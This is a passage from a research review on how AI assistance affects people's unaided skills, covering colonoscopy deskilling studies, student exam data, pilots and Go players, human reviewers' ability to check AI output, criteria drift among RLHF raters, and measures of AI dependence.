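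Wu and colleagues measured thinking more directly, as the share of time a person spent working on a puzzle before asking for help. People with a higher share improved more, but the number of requests did not predict improvement after adjusting for initial ability. This fits the idea that thinking first matters more than avoiding AI. But because participants chose when to ask, the researchers call the result an association.

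A direct test would have to assign which parts of the thinking people do themselves. Researchers could lock the assistant until a person has submitted an attempt, or have one group plan a program while the AI writes it and another group do the reverse. They would also need to check that people did their part, since someone could type nonsense to unlock the assistant. The note-taking requirement comes fairly close to such a test, and its effect was small.

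Another possibility is to use the random assignment of Z to estimate the effect of A, much as Contractor and Reyes used access to estimate the effect of use:

effect of A on K₁ = effect of Z on K₁ / effect of Z on A

The calculation is valid only if the form of help affects learning solely by changing who does the thinking. The Turkish trial probably doesn't meet that condition, because hints that teachers helped design may also explain the mathematics better, so a student could learn more from them without thinking any harder.

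## Following skills in workplaces and schools over months and years

Researchers can rarely assign doctors or schoolchildren to use AI, or to go without it, for years at a time. Instead, they find people whose use of AI changed for other reasons. They then compare those people's unassisted capability with an estimate of what it would have been without that change, so any error in the estimate makes the results less accurate.

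Many such studies use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among AI users. The arithmetic is the same as in a randomised experiment, but people are not assigned to the groups at random, so researchers have to assume that both groups' scores would have moved in parallel without AI. They can check whether the scores did so before anyone used AI, but not whether they would have continued to.

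### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known field evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous, such as adenomas. Hospitals judge doctors by the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma, because patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

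Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor worked. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a news report for *Nature*, that the doctors had the system on only some days. The researchers compared only procedures done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

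*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before AI (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been. Every doctor had already performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, so if AI caused the fall, they lost skill they already had (deskilling) rather than missing the chance to learn it.

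The study was observational. Some secondary accounts mistakenly call it randomised, perhaps because the centres belonged to the network of a trial called ACCEPT.

The study compares the doctors with themselves a few months earlier, so anything else that changed in those months could have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the objections that critics published in the same journal. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection rates. The study had only 19 doctors. Two other outcomes, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, though a real loss of skill should have lowered them too.

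The difference between patients may matter because every procedure was done without AI before the system arrived, but only some were afterwards. If the centres tended to use the system for higher-risk patients, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Statistical adjustment can correct for this only as far as the differences between patients were recorded.

The critics also noted that the study did not report withdrawal times, the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out. Shorter inspections would suggest that doctors took less care on days without AI, while equally long inspections that found less would suggest that they had become worse at spotting growths. The researchers lean towards the first explanation. They think continuous exposure to AI makes clinicians less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it.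 Doctors might lose the habit of taking less care within weeks of the AI's removal, whereas a lost skill could take much longer to rebuild.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examined how doctors perform once AI is taken away. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The team counted procedures in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 mm across.

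| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier procedures | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 earlier procedures | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The study detected no lasting gain or loss in either group of doctors. Before adjustment, the less experienced doctors seemed to have kept more than half of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences were associated with more growths in this study. After adjustment, their odds of finding a growth were 1.03 times those at the start (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced doctors' odds were 0.93 times those at the start (0.76 to 1.12).

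The study could have missed a moderate loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase, and the whole group was gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

Both studies could be right if, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest may happen, detection suffers while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, then recovers once the AI is gone. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths for them. Testing the idea would require following the same doctors through both situations, ideally with the days of AI use assigned at random. A hospital could do this far more easily than withhold AI for years.

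### Cancer specialists over a year

Observers who spend time in a workplace can notice changes that hospital registries don't record. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed the first twelve months of an AI planning tool at a five-site North American hospital system. The tool proposes how to aim radiation at a tumour while sparing the organs around it. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and seven dosimetrists, the specialists who work out detailed treatment plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked.

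The tool succeeded by the hospital's usual measures, making planning 15 percent faster and the plans slightly better. But the researchers saw that one dosimetrist, who would normally have made three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. A senior oncologist told them, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

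During one workshop, Ehsan and colleagues asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to plan a treatment without the AI. The dosimetrists managed it, but took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable, which the researchers describe as deskilling. This is the only part of the study that resembles a test of unassisted capability, and it is very weak evidence. With so few people, one informal task and no comparison group, nobody can tell whether the dosimetrists had lost skill, had a harder case, or were strained by working in front of colleagues.

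The participants' own accounts are more numerous but not independent of one another. They discussed their worries in workshops, and after one doctor spoke of losing clinical instincts, others described past near-misses that they had not previously connected with loss of skill. They may have been noticing something real, or fitting old events to a new explanation. During the year, the researchers also changed the tool to show who had altered a plan and why, partly to discourage people from relying on the AI too much.

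The study is more useful as a guide to what later studies should measure. The drop from three or four candidate plans to one or two is a directly observed change in realized allocation. A hospital could count candidate plans routinely and time dosimetrists on the same few cases every six months. Some staff had already found ways to stay in practice. One planned a case without the AI every week, and a physicist ran a weekly contest to predict the AI's plan.

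### Nine schools in a Chinese county

Schools routinely test students without AI, so they offer much better data on unassisted capability. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of records on 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 at nine schools in central China. The local education bureau supplied homework scores, the time between opening and submitting each assignment, and marks from monthly closed-book exams. In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80 percent had by the time of the survey.

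The students started at different times, so the researchers made a separate comparison for each starting month. For students who started in month g, the estimated effect in a later month t is

effect = (Kₜ − K₍g−1₎ for these students) − (Kₜ − K₍g−1₎ for students who never started)

They then averaged the results over all the starting months.

Before the starting month, the exam scores of users and never-users differed by only about 0.2 percent and moved in parallel. Afterwards, the gap widened for about six months and then levelled off. Users' homework scores rose by 18 percent, and their average time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45, but their closed-book exam scores fell by 20 percent relative to never-users. Each monthly exam mostly covers recent lessons, so the gap mainly reflects learning that users missed.

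The fall in exam marks equals 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for education research. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes compares it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in a well-regarded trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria. The figure is so large partly because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each student's marks over seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less between students than marks in one subject, so the same fall equals more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the fall was 22 percent, or 0.84 standard deviations. That percentage is close to the 17 percent loss in the Turkish trial of an ordinary chatbot.

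The main threat to the result is that something else may have happened to students around the time they started using AI. Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parent leaves to work in another region. The child's schoolwork suffers, the child turns to AI to keep up, and the decline is wrongly attributed to AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that falls of more than 20 percent within six months almost never happen without AI, and that they found only five cases among students who were not using it at the time. Troubled students may have left that group by taking up AI, but such falls were also rare in 2022 and 2023, when few students used it. Family shocks therefore cannot account for the whole effect, though they could account for some of it.

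A second weakness is that students had to recall their starting month, sometimes from more than two years earlier. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered their accounts, but nobody knows how many did. Random errors would mostly just blur the timing. It would be worse if students whose marks had collapsed tended to date their AI use from the collapse, because that would create a drop at exactly the reported month.

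Other checks supported the study. The fall was about 23 percent on county-wide exams, which were the same for every school and so would not reflect teachers changing their own exams as more students used AI. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5 percent, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30 percent. A harmful effect of AI would produce this pattern, but so would struggling students turning to AI more often.

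The figures that newspapers and campaigners repeat most, falls of 18 and 24 percent on the college and high-school entrance exams, are less secure. Students sit each exam only once, so the researchers could not check for parallel trends and had to use ordinary exam marks as the starting point. The figures also cover only students who had used AI for at least two years, and few students had started that early, by mid-2023. The strongest third of students tended to start earlier and also lost more, so the figures probably overstate the loss for a typical student. Averaged over all users, the fall was about 7 percent on both exams, though many had started only recently.

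Most users seem to have had AI do their homework. More than five months after starting, 81 percent of them finished it in under 50 minutes, faster than even the quickest non-users. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes got about the same exam marks as non-users who spent as long. But these users chose to keep working, and may have had stricter parents or a better idea of how to study, so their marks don't show that AI is harmless to students who keep working. There is no evidence about very long hours. *The 50 percent problem*, an essay against AI in schools, cites figures supplied by Strömberg showing that only four students who had used AI for more than five months ever spent over 65 minutes.

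It is still puzzling that users' marks fell by 20 percent when they saved only two to three hours a week, about 5 or 6 percent of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues argue that homework teaches more per hour than most study because it makes students retrieve what they have learned, and that students probably outsourced other schoolwork too. Both explanations are plausible, but the data don't test either.

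The loss may also be shrinking. The loss five months after students started using AI fell from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in June 2025. AI tools improved over the same period, so better tools have not so far meant larger losses in this county. Students or teachers may have adapted. The study's estimates imply that AI had lowered the county's average monthly exam score by 9.9 percent by June 2025. A loss close to that size on the entrance exams, which are the same across the province, should show up in a comparison with counties where fewer students used AI. That comparison would not depend on anyone's memory of when they started using it.

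### Word problems against graph problems

Researchers who can't see who uses AI can compare tasks instead of people. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, did this with ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill, which employs four of the paper's five authors. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems are much harder to hand over, because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. Changes that affect all mathematics equally, such as a weaker year group, should affect both kinds of problem, so the graph problems serve as the comparison group:

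effect of AI availability = change on word problems − change on graph problems

In 3.2 million learning interactions, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Over eleven quarters, it fell by 27 percent among college students, 31 percent among high-school students and 9 percent among middle-school students. It did not detectably change among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use chatbots.

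The team then studied a placement test that decides which mathematics course new college students may take. Some colleges supervise the test and others let students take it at home. Response times on word problems fell by about 12 percent relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests, but did not change in supervised ones. Students had evidently not become quicker at word problems themselves, so chatbots are the most likely reason they answered faster at home.

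The evidence about learning comes from 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions that the platform had assigned at random, a much smaller dataset than the headline figure of 3.2 million. Among these answers, the odds of solving a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems (confidence interval 2 to 44 percent), whereas in unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 percent.

A fall in odds is easy to misread. If 80 percent of answers are correct, the odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1. A 25 percent fall makes them 3 to 1, or 75 percent correct. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a fall from about 80 to about 60 percent correct as a 25 percent reduction in odds, but that drop reduces the odds by more than 60 percent.

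Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could explain why results fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. But the two changes could have different causes. Students' use of chatbots during unsupervised tests would be enough to explain the rise, and the supervised fall could come from something else that affects word problems in particular, such as weaker reading after the pandemic. Supervised results for the two kinds of problem did move in parallel before ChatGPT, but those data begin only in mid-2020, during the pandemic, so that whole period was unusual.

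The study also cannot connect practice with test results for individual students, because the students whose learning times fell are a different group from those who took the placement test. The platform doesn't record AI use either. A link between less practice and poorer retention is still the most natural reading, since it agrees with the classroom trial in Turkey and the results from the Chinese schools. The platform data add evidence that students' habits changed on a very large scale without any experimenter's involvement, but they give a much less precise estimate of the harm to learning.

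*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) applies the same logic to whole courses, comparing those more and less exposed to AI. Its main estimates for grades lie between 0.01 and 0.04 grade points, and none differs significantly from zero. Failure and withdrawal rates did not clearly change either. This null result is weak evidence about unassisted capability, because university grades often combine coursework with exams, so better essays written with AI could offset worse exam answers.

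The university study also shows why the choice of baseline matters. In early 2020, the grade gap between more and less exposed courses moved by 0.16 points, several times the later estimates of AI's effect, and by late 2022 it had closed again. A researcher who used the pandemic years as the baseline would have mistaken that recovery for an effect of ChatGPT.

### Pilots, accountants, older adults and Go players

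Generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years, so evidence on longer periods has to come from other technologies. Cockpit automation is the usual comparison. Margondai and colleagues summarise research by Casner and colleagues from 2014, which found that pilots accustomed to automation kept most of their manual flying skill but got worse at the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of the aircraft's situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, adds navigation and the recall of procedures to the skills that faded, and notes that pilots seldom practised these skills.

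Lenharo describes a longer case, a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team examined a group of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system's removal was a real workplace event, and the loss of skill showed in their work.

Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin that pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults. Those who used everyday digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment than those who used it less. The difference could reflect education, income or health, or people giving up their computers as their memory fails. Even if technology does protect the ageing brain, the finding doesn't conflict with the accountants' experience, because a person can stay mentally sharp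 while forgetting how to do a particular job.

Professional Go players offer the clearest example of people who improved by learning from AI. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players began to train with programs much stronger than any human. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to rate professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It found that players made better decisions and tried new moves more often after such programs appeared. Professionals compete without AI, so tournament games test their unassisted capability. However, the study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, and a program's ratings may favour players who have adopted its style.

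The skills people kept practising explain these cases better than how advanced the technology was. The accountants forgot how to do tasks they had stopped doing. Go players still chose every tournament move themselves and used the programs to find their mistakes afterwards. Calculators fit the pattern too. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators became better at problem-solving. Those pupils still had to decide what to calculate. A chatbot can make that decision for them, which is the main reason to doubt that calculators are a good precedent for chatbots. Margondai and colleagues regard this difference as a hypothesis with only limited evidence so far.

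By this reasoning, the Go precedent should apply to a doctor who reads a scan and commits to a diagnosis before comparing it with the AI's. The accountants are a better guide to what happens to a student who pastes every assignment into an AI. Knowing that an unaided test lies ahead doesn't seem enough to keep people practising. The Chinese students faced exams that would decide which high school or college they could attend, yet most still had AI do their homework. A Go player can trace a lost game to a particular move the same evening, but the students' marks fell over about six months, and they may never have connected the decline with AI.

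## Testing whether people can still check and correct AI

No skill matters more directly to alignment than the ability to tell good AI output from bad, because RLHF and human oversight both depend on people who have it. A reviewer who loses this ability may never notice, because faulty answers still look fine to him, whereas an accountant who has forgotten a routine task finds out the first time she has to do it.

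People's ability to check work can also change separately from their ability to do it. An editor may write slowly but immediately spot the flaw in a reporter's argument. Researchers therefore can't use a test of how well people write code to infer how well they can still judge code that an AI wrote.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that automation weakens the people who supervise it. The paper is mainly about industrial plant operators. Automation leaves them with two jobs, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, but removes the practice that both jobs require.

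An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades with disuse, so a veteran who has spent years watching the controls may perform like a beginner when he takes over. He also takes over when something has gone wrong and he needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge thought operators could build such knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, so they had skills to lose (deskilling). She warned that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would never have learned (foregone learning).

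Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

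People who review AI-written text or code have some advantages over a plant operator. They have a finished piece of work to examine, they can often take their time, and they still find errors often enough to stay alert. These advantages shrink as AI systems make fewer mistakes and take on longer tasks. Bainbridge argued from experience and a few earlier studies, and later evidence supports her only in part. The pilots described earlier, for example, kept most of their manual skill but lost more of their thinking skills.

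Her main remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, much as one staff member in the cancer-specialist study planned a case without AI every week. Where that is impossible, operators can practise on a simulator. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to cover general strategies for solving problems. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training people.

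### What a decline in checking would cost

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 reports a month and makes an error in 50 of them. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, so 10 get through. Two years later the AI is the same, but the reviewers catch only 60 percent, so 20 get through. Testing the AI alone would show no change, although the organisation now publishes twice as many errors.

missed errors = errors made × (1 − share caught)

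To offset the reviewers' decline and bring missed errors back down to 10, the AI would have to make half as many errors, 25 instead of 50 (25 × 0.4 = 10). A smaller decline among better reviewers can have the same effect. If the share they catch falls from 95 to 90 percent, missed errors also double, and the AI must again halve its errors to compensate.

Even halving the AI's errors may not be enough, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors are obvious and 20 are subtle. At first the reviewers catch all the obvious errors and half the subtle ones, for a total of 40. Later they catch only the 30 obvious ones. If the developers then halve the AI's errors by removing 25 obvious ones, the reviewers still miss all 20 subtle ones. The error rate would also have to fall further if the workload grew. With 2,000 reports a month and a 60 percent catch rate, it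 would have to fall from 5 percent to 1.25 percent to keep missed errors at 10.

A fair test of checking skill mixes faulty and sound work and counts false alarms as well as errors caught, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. It is also better to run the test apart from live work. Bainbridge advised against artificially increasing a system's failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system.

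Paying reviewers for accuracy may not help much. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels assigned by an AI and could correct the wrong ones. Those who thought well of AI left more errors uncorrected, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. The experiment did not follow people over time, so it does not show whether they get worse at correcting AI.

### The epistemic transfer protocol

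In September 2026 Trattner published a five-phase protocol for testing whether people who use AI to check claims become better or worse at checking them without it. It measures "epistemic transfer", the effect of earlier AI-assisted checking on how well a person later judges new claims without AI, compared with the effect of some other activity. As in a complete AI-removal test, the final test uses new material and comes after a delay.

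1. Everyone judges a set of claims without AI.
2. The researchers randomly assign people to one of four activities. An "answer-first" group sees the AI's verdict and explanation before judging each claim. An "evidence-first" group sees the evidence and must commit to a judgement before the AI reveals its verdict. An active-practice group checks similar claims without AI. The last group spends the same amount of time on something unrelated.
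3. The two AI groups judge more new claims straight away, and chance decides when the AI is available.
4. After an interval such as 7 to 14 days, all four groups judge new claims without AI.
5. The researchers tell participants the truth about the claims and give them reliable sources.

Two quantities separate lasting skill from temporary help:

Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) = delayed accuracy after AI practice − delayed accuracy after the comparison activity

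Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) = accuracy with the AI now − accuracy without it now

ETE is the difference that earlier use has made to what people can do unassisted. TRC measures only how much the tool adds at the moment. Despite TRC's name, a high value doesn't mean that anyone has lost skill or become dependent, because a good tool will produce a high value even in people who are learning fast.

In a hypothetical example from Trattner, AI adds 20 points to accuracy in the immediate test. After a delay, people who practised with AI judge 70 percent of claims correctly, as do people who practised without it, while people who did something unrelated score 60 percent. Compared with practice without AI, ETE is zero. Trattner calls this combination of an immediate gain and zero ETE "verification on loan", since the extra accuracy lasts only while people have the tool. Compared with no practice, ETE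 is +10, so the tool has also helped people learn. The first comparison is relevant to a news organisation that would otherwise have trained its staff, and the second to one that would have done nothing.

A statistically non-significant ETE isn't enough to show that two groups did equally well. Researchers have to state beforehand the largest difference they would ignore, such as five percentage points, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin.

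Nobody has yet run the full protocol. Trattner illustrates it with a related study of health claims, in which 552 US adults practised with answer-first AI, evidence-first AI or no AI. About eight days later, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new claims. The study detected no advantage for evidence-first over answer-first, and the estimate slightly favoured answer-first (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.002). In the immediate test, accuracy was 19 points higher with AI than without it in the answer-first group, and 28 points higher in the evidence-first group. But both groups had AI for the first four claims and lost it for the last four, so tiredness could explain some of either gap.

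The study's assistant always gave the correct verdict, so participants never had to catch a mistake. This limits what the study can show about oversight. Trattner recommends that researchers studying error detection make some of the advice wrong, independently of how hard each claim is. Developers could use the same design with AI-written code or medical notes instead of news claims.

### A month of checking news with a chatbot

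The multi-week evidence Trattner cites comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, by Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025). They recruited 105 adults in the US and UK, of whom 67 completed three sessions over four weeks and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fabricated. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them to correct any mistakes. Finally, they judged new items alone.

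Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points while the chatbot was available. When people judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline was on fabricated items. Accuracy on real items didn't change significantly, so people had not simply started to call more things real, which would have raised it.

The judgements people made at the start of each session are better evidence of lasting change, because by then they had been away from the chatbot for two weeks. Scores on these judgements fell by 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15.3 to a gain of 1.7, which is consistent with either a real loss of skill or none. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall at the end of sessions could reflect tiredness, or a habit of letting the chatbot do the work, which wears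 off between sessions.

The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom with the study could also have lowered scores. Participants also discussed only about a dozen items with the chatbot over the month, which is little exposure to erode a skill they had used for years. The study is better evidence that the conversations failed to teach people to detect fakes than that they weakened an existing skill. In the team's earlier single-session experiment with 80 people, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), accuracy rose from about 60 to 90 percent with the chatbot and returned to 60 percent on new items without it.

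Participants' impressions of their own learning were unreliable. Eighteen of the 67 at first doubted that the chatbot had taught them anything but later became more confident that it had, while the group's unaided scores did not improve. In an exploratory analysis, people did better on later fakes when the chatbot had asked guiding questions, but the team tested many patterns and some will have appeared by chance.

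Other tasks have given neutral results. Trattner cites a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people performed better while they had AI help but showed no detectable gain or loss of skill afterwards.

### Confidence in answers that people cannot prove

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) studied how students and staff at a German university campus solved problems over about six months. They surveyed 21 volunteers in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third, with some people leaving or joining between waves. They had no control group and ran no statistical tests. They scored participants' answers to four mathematics problems but relied on participants' own reports of their confidence.

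By the third wave, 96 percent of respondents used AI daily, up from 52 percent in the first. Accuracy fell from 95 percent on a simple percentage problem to 48 percent on an optimisation problem with several constraints. On the hardest problems, the share of people who believed their answer was correct was 35 percentage points higher than the share who were correct. Fewer people thought they could prove their answer than believed it was correct. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in working with AI has moved from producing solutions to verifying them.

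The study can't show that anything changed, because people do worse on harder problems with or without AI, and different people answered in each wave. Only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem were asked how confident they were, so the 35-point gap may compare two different groups. The accuracy figures match 20 correct answers out of 21 on the easiest problem and 11 out of 23 on the hardest, so one person answering differently would change either figure by four or five points.

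Distinguishing between believing an answer and being able to prove it is still useful. A better model would narrow the gap between belief and accuracy even if its users learned nothing, because more of the answers they accepted would be correct. Asking people to show why an answer is right would test their own contribution, but in this study they only rated whether they could do so.

### Criteria drift

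Raters can also change what they count as a good answer. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for changes in people's standards as they grade AI outputs. The researchers watched nine software developers grade outputs from tasks such as pulling the names of things out of tweets, using a tool that turned their criteria and grades into automatic checks.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of failure they hadn't foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of these two also mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.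 One participant said of the right standard, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

The first kind of drift looks like learning, since the developers could now name faults they would have overlooked. The second may also be learning, if the original rule was too strict, or the developers may have resigned themselves to what the AI can do. Grades alone can't tell these explanations apart. The researchers doubted that people's criteria would have stabilized with more time, because the criteria depended on the outputs people were seeing, but the study observed only short sessions.

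The harm to RLHF data depends on how a rater's standards change. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so becoming equally lenient towards both answers has no effect, but changing which faults matter does. For example, a rater might compare an output containing one entity that isn't a proper noun with an output containing five. If the rater requires every entity to be a proper noun, both outputs fail, and the rater may choose between them on style. If the rater requires only most entities to be proper nouns, the first may pass while the second fails. A reward model trained on labels from before and after such a change learns a blend of the two standards. Thumbs-up ratings are more vulnerable to changing standards because general leniency alone raises them.

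Developers can respond by having people regrade some early outputs later. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a related system for people who write instructions for AI applications. Users mark a bad output, briefly explain what is wrong and label similar cases. The system keeps these labels so users can test each new version of the instructions against their earlier judgements. In a study with 16 people, it led to more specific instructions and larger test sets than a simpler tool.

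A developer looking for lasting change in raters also has to know how much raters' labels vary without it. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses, and in 200 cases the researchers secretly swapped the choice afterwards. Even participants who later described the trick had missed most of their own swaps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that working conditions may shift the same rater's labels, and proposes ways to audit for this. A difference between a rater's first and sixth month might therefore be noise, fatigue or a real change of standards. Repeating the same comparisons several times in each period would help to tell these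 apart.

### Playing differently to train an AI

People also behave differently when they know an AI will learn from them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon as a reminder.

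Those participants rejected more of the unfair offers, which gave them $1 to $3, but responded to fair offers much as everyone else did. In a second experiment, people did the same even when only others would face the AI. Rejecting an offer sacrificed very little money, because each participant's bonus was 5 percent of the winnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore meant a 1-in-24 chance of losing 15 cents.

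Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, extended this to five experiments. They then invited people to play again and told everyone that their choices would not train an AI this time. People who had trained one before still played differently, which the researchers interpret as a new habit. This is one of the few direct demonstrations that giving feedback to an AI can change the person who gives it.

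It is unclear why participants acted as they did. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, the team did not ask them, and Kool suggested that they may simply have followed a natural urge to reject unfair offers. A follow-up, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, tested whether people would deliberately accept unfair offers to earn more now and later. They kept rejecting them, which fits intuition better than calculation as an explanation.

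RLHF raters know that they are training a model, so their ratings may express what they want AI to learn rather than what they would choose as ordinary users. Developers may welcome this when the subject is fairness, but it is a problem if they treat the ratings as a forecast of what users will like, or if raters have less benign aims. Because the effect persists, experienced raters may no longer respond as they did before they took the job. This change comes from the rater's role, so it is a separate problem from an AI changing the preferences it is judged by.

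Results from a bargaining game don't show how large the effect would be when people rate text. A developer could measure this by giving two groups the same pairs of answers to rate and telling only one group that its choices will train a model. A month later, both groups would rate new pairs that won't be used for training.

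## Measuring dependence and attachment

Dependence means finding it hard to do without the AI or to cut down on using it. An AI-removal test does not measure this, because a person can work as well as ever unaided and still be dependent. Researchers therefore use other measures, and many also study attachment, an emotional bond with the AI such as feeling close to it or sad when a conversation ends. A person can be attached without being dependent, just as people can be fond of a colleague and cope well when he changes jobs.

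### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Minutes, sessions or days of use | Why people use the AI, and whether they could stop |
| Dependence questionnaires | Self-reported reliance, excessive use, harm to other activities, withdrawal and loss of control | Problems that people don't notice or that the questions don't describe |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Preoccupation, neglected tasks, lost sleep, hiding one's use, using AI to relieve anxiety | The difference between keen use and uncontrolled use, if only the total is reported |
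| Behaviour when access is lost | Sadness, or effort to keep in contact | Problems while the AI is available; politeness can also look like attachment |
| Choice between an AI and a person | Whom someone would turn to for advice | What people actually do, if the choice is only a survey question |

Time spent is the easiest measure to collect because companies log it automatically, but how they count it matters. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 US adults aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who said they felt dependent typically used them several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length did not distinguish the two groups. A warning that appears after an hour of continuous chat would therefore miss someone who uses a chatbot forty times a day for a minute each.

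One common questionnaire, by Huang and colleagues, has five items, one for each symptom in the table. Each item is scored from 1 to 4, so totals run from 5 to 20. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Yu and colleagues published in 2024, has 11 items and totals from 11 to 44. Most people score near the bottom of that range. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports that the average in Yu's sample was 15.9 and that nine people in ten scored about 26 or less. Higher scorers also had more depression and distress. This suggests that the scale measures more than frequent use, but it doesn't show which problem came first.

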